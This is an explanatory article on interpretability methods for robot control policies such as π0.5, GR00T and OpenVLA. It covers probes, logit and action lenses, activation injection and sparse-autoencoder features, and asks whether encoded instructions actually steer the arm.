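An attention map shows which tokens the action tokens drew on, but not what information those tokens held. Researchers can look for that information in the activations themselves. If they find that a policy's activations identify the milk as the requested object, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. The model represents X.
2. Therefore, X explains the action.

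The argument also depends on the premise that the later layers used X to compute this particular action. Several 2026 studies tested this premise by changing a robot's instruction or activations and recording where the arm went.

### Probes

A probe learns to read one fact from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues trained probes to name the object in the robot's current instruction. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens into one list of numbers, $h$. The probe gives every possible object $c$ a score and picks the highest:

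$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

They fitted the weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$ by ridge regression, which pulls the score toward 1 for the right object and toward 0 for the others, with a penalty on large weights. Then they measured accuracy on examples left out of the fitting. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations.

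A made-up network with two activations shows how a probe can correctly read information that doesn't affect the robot's movement. Let $h_1$ be 1 if the instruction names the milk and 0 if it names the soup. Let $h_2$ be the position where the soup stood in training, and let the arm move to $a = h_2$. A probe that reads $h_1$ identifies the requested object every time, but changing $h_1$ doesn't change where the arm goes.

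### The logit lens and the action lens

A probe has to learn its own weights. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, reuses weights that a language model already has. After its last layer, the model rescales its activations and multiplies them by an output matrix $W$, which gives a score (a logit) for each word it might write next. The logit lens applies these final operations to the activations of an earlier layer $l$:

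$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

The result is a provisional guess at the next word, and comparing the layers shows where the guess changes.

Jiang and colleagues adapted this idea to policies that produce movements by denoising. Their "action lens" takes the action tokens' activations after layer $l$ of denoising step $s$ and passes them through the policy's own output operations, $R_s$. It then uses the result to update the partly denoised movement $x^{(s)}$, with a step size $\Delta_s$ (negative in models that subtract the output):

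$$\hat{a}^{(s,l)} = x^{(s)} + \Delta_s\,R_s\big(h^{(s,l)}\big)$$

In π0.5, with 18 layers and ten denoising steps, this gives 180 provisional movements for one decision. To measure the effect of a changed instruction $q$, the researchers average the squared differences over the $n$ numbers in the movement:

$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\hat{a}_{q,k}^{(s,l)} - \hat{a}_{\text{orig},k}^{(s,l)}\big)^2$$

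The camera images, joint positions and starting noise are the same for both instructions, so any difference comes from the words. Readings from early layers need caution, because during training the output operations received activations only from the last layer.

### The same scene with a new instruction

*Encoded but Not in Control*, the October 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, used these tools on policies that pick up the wrong object. Two of its four policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, are VLA models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images. The researchers kept each scene and the robot's starting position the same but changed the object named in the instruction, for example from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The new object was always visible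 and within reach. In simulation, it also appeared in the training data, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failures.

| Share of attempts, % | Went for new object | Completed new task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
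| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

π0.5 completed 98.2% of the tasks in this simulated suite with the original instructions, but 69.5% when the instruction named a different object. The new instruction stopped the arm from completing the old task far more often than it redirected the arm to the new one.

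Random sentences had larger effects. The researchers generated them from templates such as "Find the {adjective} {noun} and bring it to the {noun}", but still measured success at the original task. With these sentences, π0.5's success rate fell to 64.9% in LIBERO's Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% in its Goal suite. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the model can't identify the task from the camera image alone.

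The action lens also showed that language affects the computation. Random sentences changed the provisional movements most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene and then the names of absent objects. The differences generally grew toward the later denoising steps. But $D$ measures only the size of a change. If the new instruction shifts the planned hand position by two centimeters, $D$ is the same whether the hand moves toward the milk or away from it. The measurements also come from one successful rollout per model.

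The probes identified the newly requested object with essentially perfect accuracy in both VLA models, before and after fine-tuning on robot tasks, and identified the scene with close to 100% accuracy. This rules out one explanation of the failures, that the network had lost the name of the new object. However, the probes were applied to the instruction's own tokens, which include the word "milk", so high accuracy was to be expected. The results don't show that the network had linked the word to the carton in the image.

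Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, looked for that link by putting probes on the image patches of world-action models. For each patch that showed an object, the probe tested whether the instruction named that object. In a policy that followed instructions poorly, accuracy averaged 51.5% over all layers, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations in which the same scene called for different movements under different instructions, probe accuracy rose to 77.5%. The success rate of one such policy, OpenWAM, rose from 11% to 48% on new scenes. These are different models from π0.5 and GR00T, but the result suggests that "the model represents the requested object" is too vague a claim to test, because the object's name can be easy to read from the text tokens and almost impossible to read from the patches that show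 the object.

### How much the instruction contributes

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the action tokens. For action token $i$ and source token $j$, they multiplied each attention weight $w$ by the value $v$ it applies to and by the output weights $W_O$ of that attention head. They added these products over all layers and heads, and compared the sizes of the sums:

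$$e_{ij} = \sum_{l,h} w_{ij}^{(l,h)}\,v_j^{(l,h)}\,W_O^{(l,h)}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

This avoids one weakness of attention maps, which leave out the value vectors. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26 to 28% on LIBERO, about 2% on the simulated two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, and 10% on the real robot. In GR00T, the shares were 18 to 23%, about 12%, and 13.5%, respectively. Camera images or the robot's own state contributed more.

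These shares don't explain much about the failures. The instruction's share in π0.5 was more than twice as large on LIBERO as on the real robot, but the policy went for the new object about equally rarely, in 13.0% and 10.8% of attempts. A quarter of the total could also be enough if it went to the right place. The measure counts only what action tokens take directly from the instruction, but the blocking experiments in VLA-Trace suggest that words can also act through image tokens.

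An attention map of π0.5 shows where the link between word and object might fail. After the target in the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, most of the visual attention from the tokens naming the target still went to the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. This is one example, and Jiang and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of a cause.

They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning. They reduced the activations of the instruction tokens to 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain and how much only the target could. From the second layer on, all 12 components shifted toward the scene after fine-tuning. This fits training data in which each scene almost always comes with the same task, so a policy can do well by recognizing the scene. But this is a correlation, because they did not reverse the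 shift to see whether the arm would then follow its instructions.

### Replacing the activations

To find out whether an internal state moves the robot, researchers have to change the state. Grant and colleagues, who first posted their study in March 2026, recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A. They then started task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at every time step $t$ overwrote the activations at chosen layers $l$ with the recorded ones:

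$$H_t^{B,(l)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(l)}$$

In the main experiment on π0.5, they replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. To classify the result, they compared the direction of each resulting action $a_t$ with the actions recorded in normal rollouts of the two tasks:

$$\delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

A positive value means that the movement resembles the injected task more than the one in the instruction. By this measure, π0.5 replayed the injected task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Other models gave weaker or less clear results:

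| Model | Replay rate without near-ties | Replay rate with near-ties | Instructed task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The first column leaves out steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally. This matters little for π0.5 but a great deal for X-VLA, where 60% of the steps were left out. For X-VLA and GR00T, the second column also uses a different measure, the hand's velocity, which accounts for much of GR00T's drop from 57.0% to 6.7%. SmolVLA's lower rate may partly reflect a milder intervention, since the way its software runs allowed the researchers to replace only part of each layer's output.

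Even in π0.5, "replay" means only that the robot's movement resembled the injected task. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths instead of the direction of each step, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to the injected task. In one test, the replay rate was still 87% when the recorded steps were shuffled before being injected, so the measure can't be used to show that the robot repeated the task's movements in order.

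### A real arm reaches for empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the arm succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then told it to put a plush toy in a bowl while injecting activations from a block-stacking task, and to stack blocks while injecting activations from the plush-toy task.

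| Performed the injected task | Told to move the toy | Told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the weaker direction, the arm always started by reaching for the toy and changed course only after failing to grasp it.

In another 50 attempts, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. The arm still went to the recorded position every time, closed its hand on nothing or on whatever block was there, and let go at the recorded release point. When two blocks had traded places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations hold a movement to fixed coordinates rather than a general idea of the task, such as "pick up the toy".

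This conclusion is right about the injected activations, but it follows almost automatically from where the researchers injected them. After the last layer, π0.5 only has to convert its activations into a movement. If someone overwrites that layer for every action token, the live camera image has no route left by which to correct the hand. An appendix to the study makes this explicit. With the recorded starting noise as well as the recorded activations, the policy's output matched the recorded action exactly. With new noise, the output was

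$$a = a_{\text{recorded}} + (\omega_{\text{new}} - \omega_{\text{recorded}})$$

because the injection fixes the total change that denoising makes. If denoising went from −0.3 to 0.5 in the recording, it adds 0.8, so starting from 0.1 gives 0.9.

The 50 misplaced grasps show that the last layers hold something close to the finished movement, but not how the policy chose it. They don't show that π0.5 normally ignores where things are, because the unmodified policy did reach for the object in its new position when given the matching instruction.

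### What injection adds to a probe

An experiment on an earlier part of the network is more informative about that choice. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words but kept the live camera images. In the part of the network that processes images and text, they then edited the activations at the positions of those words, so that the action expert still had to find its way around the scene.

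With the filler alone, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when given the true instruction. Restoring the activations that the true instruction would have produced raised the count from 12 to 137. Adding a single direction (a fixed list of numbers, scaled) at every word position in layer 2, counting from 0, raised it from 12 to 113. A random direction of the same size resulted in 6 completions, and an edit from another task resulted in 2. Similar edits worked in GR00T, X-VLA and SmolVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which runs images and text through one shared network.

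The edit shows that the difference in activations between instructions is enough to select what the robot does, whereas a probe could have shown only that the difference exists. Edits also show where the information has its effect. In π0.5's image-and-text network, a simple classifier identified the goal best at layer 13, with 76.4% accuracy. In a pilot experiment, however, edits worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layer 13. An engineer who displayed the layer where the classifier was most accurate might therefore be showing information that had already had its effect in earlier layers.

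The experiment tested only edits that supplied a goal the policy could already carry out in that scene, with no competing instruction. It doesn't show what would happen if the instruction named the milk and the scene suggested the soup.

### Are injected states unnatural?

Injecting activations may put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, with one scene in the early layers and another in the late ones. Its behavior might then reveal little about ordinary decisions. This concern has some force here, because Grant and colleagues found that at one of the two layers, only 0.4% of the injected samples fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones.

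Their best reply is the control with random numbers, which were at least as far from normal as the injected activations. With random numbers, the robot's behavior resembled the injected task in 45.5% of 200 simulated episodes, about as often as chance, and the real arm moved incoherently. So the replay depends on the content of the injected activations, not just the disturbance.

The researchers also blended the two sets of activations, with a fraction $\alpha$ from the recording:

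$$H = (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,H_{\text{recorded}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$, only 4 of 35 episodes resembled the injected task, but successes at the instructed task had already fallen from 34 to 19. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 34 episodes resembled the injected task. The effect therefore doesn't require complete replacement, although an equal mixture of two tasks is also an unnatural state.

These controls counter the objection that any large disturbance would have the same effect. They don't establish that the unmodified robot fails by the same mechanism. Researchers have to compare injected behavior with ordinary mistakes to test that, and one such comparison led to a different account of the failures.

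Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed the instruction or the scene in 381 rollouts of π0.5 and labeled what the arm did. In 69% of rollouts, the arm followed a familiar behavior: the original task, another task from training or a mixture. In 27%, it at least approximately did what the change required. The other 4% ended in incoherent movement.

When the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them by ten centimeters, the arm followed the shifted object that now stood in the old target's place in all nine attempts. It chose the wrong object but used the camera to reach it, so the familiar behavior wasn't a return to fixed coordinates. The unmodified policy in the experiments of Grant and colleagues also found a displaced object. The two studies differ on whether fixed coordinates explain the ordinary failures, and the evidence from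 unmodified rollouts is more direct on that question.

Chen and colleagues also ran an injection experiment before the action expert. They replaced what the expert reads from the image-and-text network with a version computed from another task's first image and instruction. π0.5 then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and GR00T N1.7 in 121 of 200, compared with none in the unmodified controls. Neither model ever completed the injected task, which is unsurprising, since the expert was working from a frozen image instead of live ones.

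Their way of reading the state is also closer to what an accident investigator needs. They took 45 rollouts in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to perform another task from its training. For each one, they compared the internal state with the states that the ten training instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 cases, the closest match was the task the robot performed. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified the task in 22. Unlike the probes of Jiang and colleagues, which read what someone had asked for, this method predicts what the robot will do, even when the robot does the wrong task.

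### A signal that loses to a stronger one

If a policy's activations contain the name of the requested object but the arm goes elsewhere, the information might have no effect, or something stronger might outweigh its effect. Ji and colleagues argue for the second possibility in world-action models.

In their account, the activations at an object's patches are a sum. Each object has a part for its appearance, $v$. The object that the policy usually handles in that scene also has a "prior" signal $P$, and the object named in the instruction has an instruction signal $I$. If the policy usually takes the soup, the activations are:

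| | Milk patches | Soup patches |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction names the milk | $v_{\text{milk}} + I$ | $v_{\text{soup}} + P$ |
| Instruction names the soup | $v_{\text{milk}}$ | $v_{\text{soup}} + P + I$ |

Subtracting the soup's activations from the milk's in each row, then taking half the difference between the two results, leaves only $I$. For example, using single numbers, suppose $v_{\text{milk}} = 2$, $v_{\text{soup}} = 3$, $P = 4$ and $I = 1$. The rows give 3 − 7 = −4 and 2 − 8 = −6, and half the difference is (−4 − (−6))/2 = 1, which equals $I$.

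The researchers amplified $I$ at the patches of the requested object, without retraining the policy. On simulated picking tasks, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the robot went for the right object in 80.0% of attempts, up from 7.0%. Moving the prior signal to the requested object worked about as well, with 50.8% success. The weak signal was therefore already in a form that the later layers could use.

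This changes the meaning of "encoded but not in control", because in these models the requested object does influence the movement, but usually too little to change which object the arm picks. Researchers who run a masking test or make a small edit might see no change in the outcome and wrongly conclude that the information is unused. The experiments cover models built on one family of video generators, so the same competition may not explain how π0.5 or GR00T behaves.

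The policy can also follow new instructions under other conditions. *InstructMove* (2026) describes a test in which π0.5 received different instructions in the same 100 scenes, and a valid description could direct it to a new target. But the policy also often grasped something when the instruction named no valid target. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

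### Which words matter

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) examines the effects of particular kinds of words. For 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, it compares the original instruction with an altered one, such as a version with synonyms or with "left" changed to "right". The policy runs on the altered instruction, except that at one layer the program puts back the activations $h$ from the original:

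$$\text{effect}(l) = M\big(h_l \leftarrow h_l^{\text{original}}\big) - M\big(h_l^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the training error, which measures how far the policy's output is from the demonstrated movement. If restoring one layer changes the error a lot, information from the instruction affects the output through that layer.

In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, direction words and an empty instruction had strong effects, while synonyms and the names of absent objects had little effect. The action lens also registered its smallest changes when the instruction named absent objects. Given the strong response to "left" and "right", the failures with object names aren't enough to conclude that these policies ignore language in general. However, the study replays recorded moments and runs no rollouts, so it doesn't establish whether an arm told to use the right-hand plate would do so.

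The study also found the reverse of the probe result. Changing a direction word in GR00T's instructions barely altered the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest effects on the output. A display that highlights the biggest internal changes would miss this change.

Restoring layers one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. In the study, the estimates for GR00T closely matched the effects measured with real replacements, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, and in several layers the estimated effect for direction words was close to zero or slightly positive when the real effect was strongly negative. An engineer who used gradient estimates on π0.5 would need to repeat the important measurements with real replacements.

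### Dashboards of detected objects and predicted paths

Many displays skip heatmaps and show decoded information, such as boxes around detected cars, the object an arm is about to grasp, or a line for the predicted path. Two systems with identical screens can differ in how the displayed information $z$ relates to the action $a$. In one, the sensor data $x$ reaches the action through $z$:

$$x \rightarrow z \rightarrow a$$

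In the other, the action comes from internal activations $h$, and a separate branch produces the display:

$$x \rightarrow h \rightarrow a, \qquad h \rightarrow z$$

The first kind of display is part of the decision process, while the second is a probe. Deleting a cyclist from $z$ might make the first system release the brakes, but it can't affect braking in the second.

The test cars in Heim and colleagues' Lab2Car tests are an example of the first kind. Lab2Car turns a list of other road users into the limits that made the car brake on the test track, so a screen that shows this list shows part of the decision. An engineer can also check the list for errors, such as a missing or misplaced vehicle. But the list alone doesn't show which vehicle mattered for a given stop. To find out, the engineer would have to rerun the program with vehicles removed.

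A predicted path needs the same check. If the controller follows the displayed path, that path is part of the decision, at least until a safety backup replaces it. If a separate network predicts where the car will probably go, the displayed path can be accurate without influencing the steering.

A robot monitor that Jiang and colleagues mention is an example of the second kind. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the states of objects and actions from OpenVLA's activations, so that a larger control system could monitor the policy. OpenVLA doesn't need these readings to choose a movement. If the monitor reports "the gripper holds the bowl" and the arm then moves to the shelf, the report may be true without being the reason the arm moved. If the control system used the readings to stop the arm, they would explain the stop but not the movement before it.

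The training method of Ji and colleagues produces a display that is harder to classify. During training, they attach small linear readers to a world-action model and have them mark the requested object in the image. The training also adjusts the model, so that the object becomes easier to read from the model's activations. They discard the readers before the robot runs. With this method, OpenWAM's success rate on a test of instruction following rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

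If an engineer kept the readers and showed their output on a screen, the running policy would not use the picture, so erasing the milk from it would not affect what the robot did. But the picture would come from activations that the training had strengthened, and Ji and colleagues have evidence that this signal steers the arm, so there would be more reason to trust the picture than the output of most probes. To learn whether the signal decided a particular grasp, the engineer would still have to change the signal in the activations and see whether the arm went elsewhere.

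This question also applies to the video that world-action models predict. LingBot-VA learns to predict future images and choose actions together in a shared internal space, so its predictions may be tied to its movements. FastWAM also learns from video prediction, but when the robot runs, it skips the prediction and computes the action directly. If a developer added a video of the expected future to FastWAM's control screen, the policy would have chosen its movement without using that video.

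## Internal features and what happens when they are changed

A probe finds only what people chose to look for. If an arm picks up the soup because of the color of the tray, and nobody trained a probe for tray color, the probes won't reveal the reason. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require people to choose in advance what to look for. It is a second network that breaks a policy's activations into parts called features, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for.

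### Why single neurons are hard to name

It would be simpler to study neurons, the individual units of a layer, each of which has one number as its activation. An earlier way to show what a neuron responds to was to synthesize an image for it, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The program starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation $h_i$, with a penalty $R$ on unnatural images:

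$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[h_i(x) - R(x)\big]$$

The image shows one strong trigger for the neuron, but a neuron may have several. If the neuron responds to both soup cartons and closed grippers, the image may show only a carton.

Neurons respond to unrelated things partly because a network keeps track of more facts than a layer has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three facts as three directions:

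| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the milk | 1 | 0 |
| The gripper is closed | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The hand is above the carton | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one fact is true, the two neurons together identify it, but a value of −0.5 in neuron 1 alone could indicate either of two facts. If all three facts are true, the values add up to zero, just as they would if none were true. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the facts are true at once.

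In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in OpenVLA reliably indicate a single fact, such as that the gripper is about to close. Dozens of SAE features passed the test, but no neurons did.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns a large set of directions and rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a sum of only a few of them.

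1. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a table of weights, which gives every feature a score.
2. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$$

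Training adjusts both tables to make the loss small. For example, let $h = (1.7, 1.0)$, let the scores be 0.9, 0.1, 1.3 and 0.2, and let $k = 2$. The SAE keeps the scores 0.9 and 1.3. If the directions of those two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is (1.68, 1.04) and the loss is 0.002.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2,048-feature SAE for π0.5's image-and-text network, with at most 100 features active at a time. The formulas above omit some details of this SAE, such as how it rescales activations and keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

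The loss has no terms for grippers or cartons, so the learned features are numbered directions without names. Swann and colleagues named them using two displays. One is a trace of each feature's activation over a whole rollout, lined up with the camera frames. The other shows the moments and episodes in the dataset when the feature was most active. Feature 1129, for instance, peaked when the robot grasped an object and again when it put the object down, so it had two peaks in tasks with one object and four in tasks with two. They labeled it "grasp/place".

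Of 120 features randomly sampled from π0.5 and OpenVLA, 95 could be matched to a recognizable event or scene. But describing what a feature's strongest examples have in common doesn't test whether that description fits other examples.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore fixed a list of possible labels in advance, chose a label for each feature using one set of episodes, and tested it on others. A label passed if the fact it described was true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the fact was true. A feature labeled "gripper closes next" could pass even if it was inactive 95% of the times the gripper was about to close. A user who saw this feature active on a dashboard would learn something, but one who saw it inactive would learn very little.

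### Movements come without words

Features are easier to name in a language model, because researchers can apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and see which words it makes more probable. For a robot, the equivalent calculation gives something like "two millimeters to the left, gripper slightly more closed", which could be part of reaching for the soup, avoiding a cup or correcting an earlier error. Testing a label is also slower for a robot, because researchers have to run complete rollouts to see what changing the feature does. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues add in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that robot models have several kinds of input and often combine a transformer with denoising, so findings about language models don't automatically apply to them.

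VLA models start out as models of images and text, and they keep some of the associations with words that they learned then. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used these associations to change how a robot moved. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed direction to the activations, in proportion to how active it is. They multiplied these directions by the output matrix to see which words each one favored, and found many with a clear theme, such as "slow", "slowest" and "calm". They then held groups of such neurons at a fixed high value while the policy ran. In simulation with OpenVLA, the robot's hand moved 28% farther on average when "fast" groups were held high than when "slow" groups were.

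Another experiment used π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs movements as tokens, to control a real UR5 arm. The model had been fine-tuned on demonstrations with different lifting heights and speeds, but the instructions didn't mention these differences. Activating "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements. Activating "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, possibly because the policy's normal movements were already high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified movements while the program calculated the modified policy's movements, so the speed results describe planned movements.

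A word is only a rough label for what a neuron does to a movement. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and one neuron in their "low" group also favored "high" and "medium". In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method with color words on another real robot. It did not reliably send the arm toward the red or yellow chips, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons.

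### Starting from events in the motion

Jin and colleagues replaced words with events that a program can find in the robot's path, such as a grasp or a release. Their study covers OpenVLA and both parts of π0.5 on the four LIBERO suites.

1. *Find key moments.* A program replaces the path of the hand with straight segments, using as few corners as possible while staying within a set distance of the real path. The corners are the key moments, about four to seven per rollout.
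2. *Group them into events.* Within each task, the program groups moments with similar camera images, hand positions, gripper states and progress through the task. Position alone could confuse a grasp with a release at the same spot. Only groups that occur in at least half of the task's rollouts count as events.
3. *Rank the features.* The program compares each feature's trace around an event with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. A feature that rises from 0 to 1 when the gripper closes scores well, while one that stays at 5 throughout scores zero.
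4. *Change the top features in new rollouts* and see what the robot does.

A vision-language model also wrote a short description of each event for OpenVLA, but these descriptions were not used in the ranking. The method identifies key moments only from the path of the hand, so it can miss an event that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

### When 99.8% of the variance isn't enough

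Before changing any features, Jin and colleagues checked whether the SAE had captured the information the policy needs. At every step, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and let the robot continue. If the features contain all of that information, the robot should perform as before.

| Layer replaced | Variance explained | Normal success rate | Success rate with reconstruction |
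|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, image-and-text network, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. At OpenVLA's layer 24, the robot almost never succeeded even though variance explained was close to perfect. A dashboard of that layer's features would account for nearly all the activity there but omit something the arm needs to work.

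Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce movements. OpenVLA picks its movements from bins, so a small error in an early layer can change which bin it picks, and these errors build up as the robot moves. Failed rollouts typically ended with movements close to zero. Once the arm stops, the camera image stays the same, so the policy keeps making the same choice. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small error in its activations usually shifts the movement only a little. Errors at OpenVLA's last layer have fewer later calculations in which to grow, which fits its partial recovery there.

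The percentage of variance explained can also mislead, because it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. If one activation has a variance of 900 and another has a variance of 1, an SAE that ignores the second still explains 99.9% of the total. But if the second controls the gripper, the robot won't pick anything up. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether this happened in OpenVLA, but they found that variance explained didn't predict success.

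Jin and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each token separately, which Grant and colleagues had found essential for preserving a policy's actions.

### Suppressing features in rollouts

To change a feature, Jin and colleagues did not use the reconstruction. They left the original activations in place and added only the difference made by scaling feature $i$, whose direction is $d_i$, by a factor $\alpha$:

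$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and setting $\alpha = 1.5$ increases it by half. Whatever the SAE doesn't capture stays in $h$, so a poor reconstruction doesn't ruin the experiment.

They removed the top-ranked features one at a time and compared their ranking with two simpler ones and a random choice. The simpler rankings are "active near events", which ranks features by their average activation around events, and "active overall", which uses their average activation over the whole task.

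| Success rate, % | Normal | Changes at events | Active near events | Active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, image-and-text, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events matter clearly more than features that are merely active, which supports the method. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any top-ranked feature made the robot fail, whichever of the three rankings picked it. In the image-and-text network, no single feature mattered much.

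Milder changes were more informative. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Changing another feature added 6.1 cm in a different task, and the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts, but this feature came from the random sample. Success rates alone would have shown no effect in either case.

In the real-robot test, a single arm running π0.5 was told to approach either red or yellow chips, whose positions varied. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand farther from the named chips, while results for earlier layers were noisier. The researchers could not reliably control which color the arm approached. They kept the changes small because strong ones can cause large, unpredictable movements near people.

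### General and memorized features

Swann and colleagues asked whether a feature stands for something that recurs across tasks, such as a grasp, or for one familiar scene. They labeled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to estimate the probability that any other feature is general. For LIBERO it is

$$P = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability, and $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at all. The other terms are averages over those episodes: $o$ is how often the feature switches on, $a$ is its peak strength, and $r$ is the share of the episode that each active period lasts.

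The formula classified 97% of the features in π0.5's image-and-text network as memorized after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings. For OpenVLA, the figure was 99.6%. The difference between datasets fits the idea that varied training leads to more general features, but the absolute numbers are doubtful. Feature 1939 was active near the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, regardless of the scene, apparently because the arm was in its home position. Because it switched on only once per episode, the formula gave it a probability of only about 0.27 of being general. Even if it had been active in every episode, the probability would have been only 0.37. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

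Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of each moment into one list before training the SAE, and Ahmed and colleagues blame this pooling for the high share of memorized features. Keeping the tokens separate, Ahmed and colleagues found features whose labels held up on new starting positions and, in OpenVLA, on a new task. But their own counts weaken the objection. In each OpenVLA suite, only 28 to 59 of 16,384 features kept a label for the robot's state or next movement at new starting positions. That is less than 0.4%, close to the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classified as general. The criteria differ, however, and a feature can be general without matching anything on a fixed list. Far more labels held up in π0.5, but the simulated tests used new arrangements of the same tasks, so they don't show that the features carry over to other tasks.

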